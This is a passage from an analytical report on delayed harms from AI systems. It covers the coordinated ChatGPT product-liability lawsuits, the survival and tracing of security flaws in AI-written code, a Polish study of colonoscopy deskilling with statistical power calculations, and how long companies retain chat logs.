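The order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) combined 12 lawsuits from several counties into one proceeding in San Francisco. OpenAI supported the move, but Raine's parents and a bank representing the estate of a murdered woman opposed it. The judge paused all 12 cases until a trial judge was assigned. In the meantime, he barred motions over the exchange of evidence, though the parties still had to discuss outstanding requests. He did not decide whether GPT-4o was defective or had harmed anyone. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT ten days after the order.

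Seven of the plaintiffs had asked for this coordination, arguing in part that their cases and Raine's involved the same product "and even version". That is reasonable if "version" means GPT-4o, but OpenAI could argue that, because of the five updates, two plaintiffs used models that behaved differently.

Later cases may be harder to attribute to a particular model. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could switch a sensitive conversation to another model for a single message, according to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). A conversation that someone began with GPT-4o may therefore include replies from GPT-5. Since the retirement, old GPT-4o conversations have continued on newer models, so a relative who reopens one and asks the same question will be testing a newer model instead of GPT-4o.

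Tech Justice Law (2026) describes three lawsuits filed in October 2026 by plaintiffs it represents. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that ChatGPT caused them to suffer psychosis. The lawyers expect all three lawsuits to join the coordinated proceeding, which they describe as concerning GPT-4o, but their announcement does not identify which model Habib, Hill or Works used. James Gates filed a fourth lawsuit the same day.

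Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. They may be able to prove this without tracing an individual injury to a particular model version.

Other courts have made procedural rulings. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that one refused to end a separate lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and himself after consulting ChatGPT. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give an alleged stalker's chat logs to the lawyers of the woman who said he was threatening her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). Turner-Scott could open her son's account herself, but a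 person harmed by a chatbot's user has no such access and depends on the developer still having the records.

Nelson's parents want damages. They also want ChatGPT to firmly refuse questions about illegal drugs, and OpenAI to pause its health product until independent experts certify it as safe. PPC Land's list of their demands does not include preserving or destroying GPT-4o. Yet either side might need the model at a trial to show how often it gave such advice and whether the older model did too. The GPT-4o that remained in the API may differ from the versions Nelson used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI hasn't said in its retirement notices whether it kept those versions.

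## Security flaws in code written by earlier models

Code that GPT-4o wrote for people kept running after OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT. A security flaw in such code remains after the model is withdrawn, and may do no damage for years, until an attacker finds it.

Programmers keep most code in repositories, which store each change as a *commit*, a record of the altered lines with a date, an author and a short message. Four dates matter when a model writes a flaw into a program.

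| Date | Event | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written | A model produces the faulty code and a programmer accepts it | The commit |
| Found | A researcher, developer or attacker notices the flaw | A published warning, but often nothing if an attacker found it |
| Exploited | Somebody uses the flaw to cause damage | Server records or missing money |
| Traced | An investigator links the flaw to a commit and perhaps to a model | The investigator's report |

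Latency is the time between when a model writes a flaw and when an attacker exploits it. If a researcher finds the flaw before an attacker does and every user installs the fix, no harm occurs. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can then exploit it on machines that haven't been updated.

In February 2026, a flaw in the code of Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending platform, was exploited, discovered and traced within days. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the error priced a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12, and users and bots rushed to profit from the difference. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) attributes the faulty code partly to Claude Opus 4.6, which the project's records list as co-author alongside a human contributor. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million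 loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that a security auditor who had blamed the model later softened his criticism because senior developers could have made the same mistake. Moonwell had already lost almost $3.7 million to a similar error in November 2025. The co-author line shows that a model took part in the work, but doesn't show that the model was at fault.

The Moonwell error surfaced quickly because it cost money at once, but most flaws have no such immediate effect. *Vibe coding* means describing a program to an AI and letting it write the code. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities in 200 vibe-coded applications already running on the public internet, an average of about six each.

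### How many problems survive

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked problems in AI-written code over time. They collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 public GitHub repositories, each commit carrying a marker from one of five AI coding tools. They checked the files before and after each commit using static analysis, which looks for known bad patterns without running the code. They counted a problem as AI-introduced if it appeared only after the commit, on a line the commit had changed. They then looked for the same problem in the repository's latest version.

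The researchers found 484,366 problems. Of these, 89.3 percent were "code smells", such as unused variables, which mainly make code harder to maintain. Another 22,687 were security problems, ranging from exploitable flaws to risky coding practices. The AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

| Age of the problem | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
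| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| All | 464,900 | 22.7% |

The oldest problems were about as likely to remain as the newest. One explanation is that developers remove most problems within weeks and rarely return to the rest. But the rows cover different commits, often in different repositories, so the table doesn't follow one group of problems over time. More than half of the problems were also under three months old, so they provide little evidence about late harm.

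The 22.7 percent is approximate. Two of the researchers checked 99 problems by hand and found that 14 were false alarms and that the software was wrong about whether 15 were still present. The software also counted a problem as gone if somebody had deleted or rewritten the whole file. More importantly, the figure covers all kinds of problems, so the survival rate for security flaws could be quite different.

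Static analysis finds only problems that match a known pattern, so the study can't count flaws that no tool detects yet, which are the ones most likely to cause harm years later. It does show that easily detectable problems can last. In December 2024 the AI tool Devin wrote a web request without a time limit, so the program could wait forever if the other server didn't answer. A public code checker had a rule against this, but the line was still there when Liu and colleagues looked in 2026.

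### Flaws in human-written code last for years

Liu and colleagues did not compare AI commits with human ones, because they could not be sure that unmarked commits were made without AI. Older research gives a rough idea of how long vulnerabilities last. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated the lifetimes of more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in 11 large open-source projects, from the commit that introduced each one to the commit that fixed it. The mean was 1,501 days and the median 1,078, or almost three years. Means for individual projects ranged from about two years for Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to almost nine for the network tool tcpdump.

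If code from AI models follows the same pattern, half of its vulnerabilities will long outlast the models that wrote it. If a model were deprecated a year after release, developers would fix the median flaw in its code at least two years after its deprecation.

Ordinary bugs surface sooner than security flaws. Qu (2026) examined 125,183 bugs in Linux's kernel, the core of the operating system, and found that they lasted 2.1 years on average. The median was 0.7 years, according to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* Alexopoulos and colleagues had earlier estimated a mean of 4.7 years for kernel *vulnerabilities*. The two studies used different methods, but the gap makes sense because an ordinary bug breaks something for a user, while a security flaw can exist in a program that works normally.

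### Counting published vulnerabilities

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts with published vulnerabilities and searches their history for AI tools, the reverse of Liu and colleagues' approach. By 24 March 2026 it had scanned 46,831 security advisories (public warnings about flaws) and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* covers the first 74, about 18 from 2025 and 56 from the first three months of 2026.

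The small total is weak evidence that AI-written code is safe. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, calls the total a lower bound. The AI agent OpenClaw, which appeared to be largely AI-written, had more than 300 advisories, but the team could confirm only about 20 cases because most traces of AI were gone.

The count is also subject to right truncation. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve:

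share fixed within t days = 1 − e^(−t ÷ 1,501)

On this curve, developers fix about 6 percent of vulnerabilities within 90 days, 22 percent within a year and 70 percent within five years. In one large census, the earliest commits by Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, date from March 2025, so its oldest flaws were about a year old when the Georgia Tech count ended. Most were much younger, because the number of AI commits rose sharply from mid-2025. If these flaws follow the curve, developers had yet to fix more than three quarters of them when the count ended. However, the curve comes from large, closely watched projects written in C and C++ and may not fit a small web application.

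The rise from 18 cases to 56 has several possible causes. Programmers were using AI much more, and flaws written in 2025 had had longer to surface. The monthly figures count cases by publication date, so they don't show whether newer models write less secure code.

### Tracing a flaw back to a model

The method behind Vibe Security Radar relies on the history that a repository keeps. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in Microsoft's Data Formulator that illustrates the steps:

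1. **Find the fixing commit.** Advisories often link to it. Here, a maintainer removed the flaw several weeks after it appeared.
2. **Find the lines it repaired.** They inserted a table name supplied by the user directly into a database query, so an attacker could have added commands of their own.
3. **Find the commit that introduced those lines.** The command "git blame" shows which commit last changed each line. It would lead to one that added a feature for refreshing data.
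4. **Read the authorship marker.** This may be an account name, an email address or a "co-authored-by" line in the message. Here it pointed to GitHub Copilot.
5. **Look for the model version.** Copilot can run models from several companies, and Liu and colleagues recorded only the tool.

Vibe Security Radar then has an AI model study the vulnerability and judge whether the marked commit caused it, since a commit may have touched the same lines for an unrelated reason.

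The third step often fails. If a programmer forgot to check a user's input, the fix adds a check and may delete nothing, which leaves no old line to trace. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) tested the standard method, which dates from 2005, on Linux bugs whose origin the developers had recorded. Only about half of the commits the method identified had introduced the bug, and it found 60 percent of those that had. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.54.

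AI agents do much better. Risse and Böhme gave an agent the fix and the history of the affected files. The agent searched the older commits for short pieces of text it had picked from the fix and read the matches, which raised the score to 0.81. That still leaves many errors. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) accepts a link between a fix and the faulty commit only after a separate validation. Since 2013, Linux developers have written the identifier of the faulty commit into the fix, which avoids much of the problem.

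Some flaws have no single origin. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite a Bluetooth vulnerability in Linux that came from five commits over eight years. Flaws can also spread. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) investigates whether agents copy insecure patterns from the code around them. If a new model copies an old model's mistake, the commit history of the copy will show only the new model.

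### Where the trail breaks

Code written with AI tools often has no marker identifying the tool. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of these tools. In the December 2024 data, Copilot's configuration file appeared in 92,276 projects, but the tool had left a trace in fewer than 0.5 percent of commits. The number of commits found also depends on the search method. A search for Claude Code's account found 28,154 commits, and adding the markers in commit messages raised the total to 850,157.

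Users can often remove these markers. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, note that Claude Code lets users replace its marker with any text and that Cursor lets them switch its marker off. Microsoft's code editor changed its default for listing Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. A changed setting could therefore cause an apparent fall in the number of flaws in Copilot's code.

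Style is a poor substitute for an explicit marker when identifying AI-written code. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a score of 97.2 percent for telling five known AI agents apart, but an investigator first has to know that an agent wrote the code. Horikawa and colleagues tested detectors on this harder task of spotting AI-written code in real repositories, where about 6 percent of commits carried an agent's marker. At best, only a third of the commits the detectors flagged had one, though some of the others may have been unmarked AI work. The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. Claude Code's messages had a median of 73 words, compared with 10 for people's.

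Even a marked commit may mix human and AI work. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1 percent of accepted Claude Code contributions had undergone further changes. If a person later reformats a faulty line, git blame may attribute the line to that person. Many projects also *squash* a contribution, merging its commits into one. If a model wrote two of ten commits, the merged commit may carry a marker that seems to cover all ten, or no marker. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) therefore treats a marker as evidence that an agent participated, not as proof that a machine wrote the code.

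### What a commit should record

Even so, an investigator with a commit is much better off than the doctors in the bromide case. The commit preserves the code exactly as someone added it, along with a date. The software's owners have the commit, and everyone who copies the full repository gets the history too, so it doesn't disappear when the AI developer deletes its logs. If the marker gives only a tool's name, the date can still rule out models released later.

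A commit usually doesn't include the conversation that produced the code. Without the programmer's request, an investigator can't tell whether the model ignored an instruction to check the input or the programmer told it to skip the check. A replay test would need that request and the surrounding files.

Horikawa and colleagues urge the makers of coding agents to record attribution at the time of the commit, because nobody can recover a removed marker later. To support an investigation years afterwards, the record would need:

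- the exact model version, not an alias that can change
- the name and version of the coding tool, whose own instructions also shape the code
- the lines the model wrote, and any that a person edited before the commit
- a reference number for the session log, which can stay private if it contains secrets

The reference number is useful only if somebody keeps the log, and a 30-day retention limit is far too short for flaws that last three years. When commits are squashed, the combined commit should keep all these entries. None of this is technically difficult, since Moonwell's record already included the model version.

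### Will newer models find old flaws sooner?

Newer models can search old code much faster than people can, so they should find many flaws sooner. Experience with fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, is a reason for some caution. Fuzzers came into wide use around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average age of fixed flaws to rise at first, as fuzzers uncovered old ones, and then fall. In Linux, they saw neither change in the years up to 2020.

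According to FAUN.dev, developers found 69 percent of the kernel bugs introduced in 2022 within a year. This suggests faster discovery, but the percentage leaves out bugs that nobody had found by January 2026. If a fifth of the 2022 bugs were still hidden, the true share would be about 55 percent. The early discoveries also happened by the end of 2023, before today's coding agents existed, so those agents weren't the cause.

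Attackers can use the same models. tl;dr sec describes how the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy proposed a fix for a flaw in a web library and, within ten minutes, saw strangers testing his server for it. DeepSeek V4 Pro had taken less than a minute to write him a working attack from a vague description. Zhao adds that models tend to repeat their mistakes, so an attacker who finds one flaw can look for it in thousands of other projects. With faster searching, attackers could therefore immediately exploit flaws that would have stayed harmless for years, especially in unmaintained programs.

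A model that is better at finding flaws will help code owners only if they fix what it finds. Ordinary static analysis tools detected all of the roughly 105,000 surviving problems that Liu and colleagues counted, but the owners had either not run such tools or not acted on the results.

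## Colonoscopy in Poland: a loss of skill that no incident report would show

A flaw in a program stays in the code, where somebody can eventually find it. But when people lose a skill because they rely on AI, which researchers call *deskilling*, there may be no faulty output to find, since every answer the AI gave could have been correct. The harm appears only when people have to work without the tool, which may not happen for years. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

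The best-known evidence that AI can affect experts in this way comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software can help by marking suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

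### What happened at the four centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in November and December 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. This made it possible to see how doctors worked without AI once they were used to having it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

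| Period | Examinations | Found an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About three months before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| About three months after, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| About three months after, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, such as age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

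At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. It is unclear how much this matters for the patients' health. The doctors still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas (the most dangerous kind) per examination, but these are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half.

### Why nobody could have reported it

When a doctor misses an adenoma, the patient hears that the examination was normal. If cancer develops years later, the patient would have no reason to blame AI, because the software was off that day. Even a complete log of the software's outputs would not include the examination.

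The doctors could hardly have noticed the decline either. Each performed an average of 34 unassisted examinations in the second period. They would have found an adenoma in about ten of these at the old rate, and in seven or eight at the new rate. Chance alone often produces a difference of two or three patients. Four of the doctors improved, and at one centre the rate fell only from 21.7 to 20.9 percent.

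The fall became clear only when the researchers combined results from all four centres. Between April and October 2022, they collected the data from examination reports. They published the study in August 2025, more than three years after the last examination. They could make the comparison only because the trial had created days without AI. A hospital that used the software every day would have had no unassisted examinations to check.

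### Was AI the cause?

The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that doctors may have missed more growths because they were tired or had less time. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the result. Their statistical adjustment can't separate the effect of the workload from that of the AI, because the workload rose at about the same time as the centres introduced the AI.

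The detection rate with AI was 25.3 percent, which was also lower than the 28.4 percent recorded before AI was introduced. In an earlier randomised trial, this software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the original rate to about 34 percent. Something may therefore have reduced detection both with and without AI. The cause could be a heavier workload, or deskilling if doctors also searched less carefully while the software was on. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may have worsened the unassisted examinations that trials use for comparison, in which case those trials exaggerate its benefits.

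The fall was also uneven. Among the five women, detection fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while among the 14 men it fell only from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. The women performed about a quarter of the later unassisted examinations but accounted for about two thirds of the shortfall. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. The researchers note that this could be regression to the mean. An unusually good three months will probably be followed by more ordinary ones, even if nothing has changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

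Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might just have changed their habits. A change of habit may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but the risk to a patient whose adenoma is missed is the same in either case.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to have changed for other reasons in so short a period. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori were more cautious. They called the work "hypothesis-generating" and wanted trials to establish whether the effect was real.

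### Two studies that found no loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the growth is an adenoma.

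| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors still had it on other days. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. But the experienced doctors' result is compatible with a fall to about 23 percent, so the study does not rule out a lasting loss.

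The other study took place at a single centre in Japan, which put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 examinations and found no decline in detection when doctors worked without AI. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved. But the doctors worked both with and without AI, so nobody knows whether they would have improved more if they had never used it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomed the findings but noted that the research team included developers of the software.

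Henry and East noted in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) that doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggested that the software might distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the cancers were too large for AI to have made much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. If so, such differences could also have affected the team's reassuring result on deskilling.

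### How many examinations a study needs

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (80 percent *power*) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a fall in a detection rate from p₁ to p₂, the number of examinations they need in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate: (1.96 + 0.842)². For the Polish figures:

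n = 7.85 × (0.203 + 0.174) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 820

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the required number, because the difference is squared. The last column shows how long the four Polish centres would take to collect the second group at their rate of 648 unassisted examinations every three months.

| Fall in detection rate | Examinations in each group | Time to collect the second group |
|---|---|---|
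| 28.4% to 22.4% | 820 | 4 months |
| 28.4% to 25.4% | 3,430 | 16 months |
| 28.4% to 26.9% | 13,950 | More than 5 years |

The Polish study was slightly too small by this standard. In a study of its size, only a measured fall of more than about 4.5 points is statistically significant. If the true fall was 3 points, any significant result would have overstated it by at least half.

The Norwegian study had enough examinations by experienced doctors to have roughly a 90 percent chance of detecting a lasting fall of 6 points, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a fall of 3. These calculations treat every examination as independent, but examinations by the same doctor tend to resemble one another, so a study that compares different groups of doctors needs more examinations.

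### What monitoring for slow harm requires

Researchers need a baseline from before people start using the AI. If the Polish centres had begun measuring in January 2022, they would have seen detection rates of 22.4 percent without AI and 25.3 percent with it, and might have concluded that the software was simply helping. In many workplaces, it is already too late to collect a baseline for chatbots. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct one from old work, as Budzyń and colleagues did from examination reports, but only if somebody kept that work.

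They also need to measure an outcome whether or not anyone complains, much as drug regulators search health records for heart attacks that no doctor has reported. For deskilling, this means testing people without the AI. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the software off. The outcome also has to matter. Doctors could find more tiny adenomas without preventing more cancers, so the trial that the Polish centres joined is meant to follow cancer cases and deaths, according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*.

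A comparison group would have shown whether detection also fell at centres that were busier but had no AI. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which randomly selected US veterans' hospitals and clinics received AI devices. Detection rose by 4 percentage points at the sites with AI and fell slightly at the others, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The study measured the benefit of having AI available, not its effect on doctors' unaided skill. The same design could test for deskilling if the sites with AI also turned the devices off on randomly chosen days.

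A study with a comparison group needs about four times as many examinations as a simple before-and-after study. To detect a 6-point fall at centres with AI relative to centres without it, researchers would need about 1,710 examinations from each group of centres before AI was introduced and another 1,710 from each group afterwards. That is about 6,800 in total, compared with 1,640 for a before-and-after study.

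### When the model changes during the study

Follow-up also has to continue after a new version replaces the old one. Pedersen and colleagues used version 2 of their software throughout a study that ran from 2021 to 2025. Researchers studying chatbots could rarely keep to one version, because developers often replace a model within the 16 months that the Polish centres would need to detect a 3-point fall.

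Suppose a hospital uses versions A, B and C of a model for five months each, and doctors' unassisted detection rate falls by one point during each period, from 28.4 to 25.4 percent. Each version may have done equal damage. Or version A may have led doctors to search less carefully, and the habit grew worse under B and C even though those versions were harmless by themselves. A comparison group without AI could rule out workload as the cause and measure the effect of using AI in general. But it could not show which version caused the decline, because every doctor used the versions in the same order and carried any lost skill from one to the next.

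A short experiment avoids this problem but is too brief to detect slow harm. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about the task afterwards, those with the assistant scored an average of 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The researchers could easily keep the assistant the same for a single task, but the quiz can't show whether the engineers would be worse programmers a year later.

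*Staggered rollout*, in which different groups receive a new version at different times, is a partial remedy. In this invented example, a health system randomly divides its hospitals into four groups:

| Hospitals | First six months | Next six months |
|---|---|---|
| North | Version A | Version A |
| South | Version A | Version B |
| East | No AI | Version A |
| West | No AI | No AI |

In the second period, the hospitals in North and South have used AI for equally long, so a difference between them suggests that version B or the switch itself is the cause. North and East both use version A, but North has used it for longer, so comparing them helps show whether the harm builds up. West shows how much detection changes without any AI.

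Each group would still need thousands of examinations to reveal a small difference, and West's hospitals may not agree to wait. Other changes can also distort the comparison. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* studied a staggered introduction of AI software for writing medical notes in emergency departments. A new note template arrived at the same time. Clinicians with and without AI both used it, so comparing the two groups removed part of the template's effect, which a before-and-after comparison could not have done.

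The developer also has to keep both versions available for the whole study. Companies already release some updates in stages, but OpenAI's flawed GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached everyone in two days, which is far too short a time to compare how two versions affect people's skills.

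## The New York Times order: how long to keep chat logs

For about four and a half months in 2025, a US court made OpenAI keep nearly all consumer ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted. The case concerned copyright, but it shows what keeping everything in case somebody needs it later would involve.

### How the order came about

The New York Times, eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting allege that OpenAI trained its models on their articles and that people use ChatGPT to get copies without paying. Stored conversations could show how often people do this. OpenAI told the Times's lawyers in February 2024 that it did not keep every conversation, and ten months later the publishers asked it to stop deleting conversations.

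Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused that request in January 2025, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still had not said it would do so without a court order, and the publishers had argued that the number of deleted chats was significant. Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, required the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

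Three days later, Wang declined to reconsider, so OpenAI took its objection to the district judge. OpenAI (2025) argued that it already had tens of billions of saved conversations, far too many to examine one by one, so both sides would have to work from a sample anyway. It said the publishers had implicitly accepted that at least 99.994 percent of the data they wanted preserved was irrelevant to their claims. The rest could still be as many as 600,000 conversations in every ten billion. OpenAI also said that it had promised users it would delete their chats, and that full compliance would take months of engineering work, at a cost redacted from the public version of the filing.

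The publishers answered that saved chats might not be representative. Suppose users delete 10 percent of their chats, and 1 in 100 deleted chats contains a copied article, compared with 1 in 1,000 saved ones. A sample of saved chats would suggest a rate of 0.1 percent, but the true rate would be 0.19 percent. OpenAI objected that nobody had any evidence of such a difference. Judge Sidney Stein nevertheless upheld the order on 26 June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used them to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

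The same bias could affect research on harm, since people may be especially likely to delete conversations about drugs or self-harm. The publishers mainly needed to know how often something happened, and a good sample is enough for that. But an injured person needs one particular conversation, which a sample will almost never contain.

### What OpenAI still has to keep

The two sides negotiated an end to the order. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended the duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts associated with about 90 listed web domains,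 most of them apparently news sites.

Even at its broadest, the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their text at all, as OpenAI's chief operating officer explained in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (Lightcap, 2025). The remaining archive covers April to September 2025, and only a small legal and security team can open it. It probably begins in April because OpenAI had not yet erased chats that users deleted in the 30 days before the order.

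By coincidence, the archive covers the over-flattering GPT-4o update and the last weeks of Sam Nelson's life. Even if he had deleted his conversation of 17 May, OpenAI would probably still have a copy, though it would have been free to erase that copy in the autumn if he had lived in London. But OpenAI is allowed to use the archive only to meet legal obligations, so researchers can't search it for signs of harm.

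The publishers also obtained an order for a sample of 20 million saved chats, with personal details removed. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI supplied the sample in December 2025 with so much blacked out that the court reportedly called it unusable. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused the company of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them. In 2025, OpenAI had denied deleting any data in response to the lawsuit.

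### How long companies keep conversations

Without a court order, how long chat logs are kept depends on the company, the product and whether an automatic system has flagged the conversation. The consumer rules in this table come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
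|---|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default |
| Deleted consumer chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed it |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days (business accounts) | 72 hours |
| Business use through the API | Up to 30 days by default | Up to 30 days | 55 days (Gemini API) |
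| Zero-retention contract | No text stored | No text stored, but usually unavailable for the most capable models | Depends on the contract and model |
| Flagged conversation | Longer if security or the law requires it | Up to 2 years | Up to 90 days (Google Cloud) |
| Automatic safety scores | Up to 30 days (API) | Up to 7 years if flagged | No separate period |

The business rules have many exceptions. OpenAI stores some API conversations until the customer deletes them, and even under a zero-retention contract it keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse. The 30 days in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* apply to the API, while chats in its workplace products remain until someone deletes them. The 55 days for Google come from its *Abuse monitoring*. On its cloud platform, Google logs flagged prompts for up to 90 days but by default exempts customers with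 a negotiated master agreement.

Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable models in June 2026, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone tries hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt. According to the company's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can temporarily avoid the requirement while Anthropic introduces storage that customers control. The policy is meant to catch misuse within weeks, so it does little to help someone who discovers an injury a year later.

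If a chatbot had caused the harms described earlier, some records would still exist when someone discovered them, and the next table shows which. For code, it uses the time until developers fixed the flaw instead of the time until discovery.

| Harm | Time | 30-day log | 18-month chat | Flagged chat, 2 years | Flagged chat's scores, 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide poisoning | About 3 months | Gone | Available | Available | Available |
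| Median security flaw in human-written code | Almost 3 years | Gone | Gone | Gone | Available |
| Median safety problem with a new drug | 4.2 years | Gone | Gone | Gone | Available |
| Cancers from DES | At least 15 years | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |

If flaws in AI-written code follow the lifetime curve for human-written code, developers will fix about 2 percent of them within 30 days, 39 percent within two years and 82 percent within seven. The last two columns are also optimistic because they apply only to conversations that an automatic system flagged, but a question about salt substitutes breaks no usage rule.

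Saved consumer chats are the main exception to this early loss. Nelson's parents could read his chats because he had not deleted them. For an app built on the API, the business that runs the app may have the best record, and it sets its own retention rules.

### Should companies keep everything for longer?

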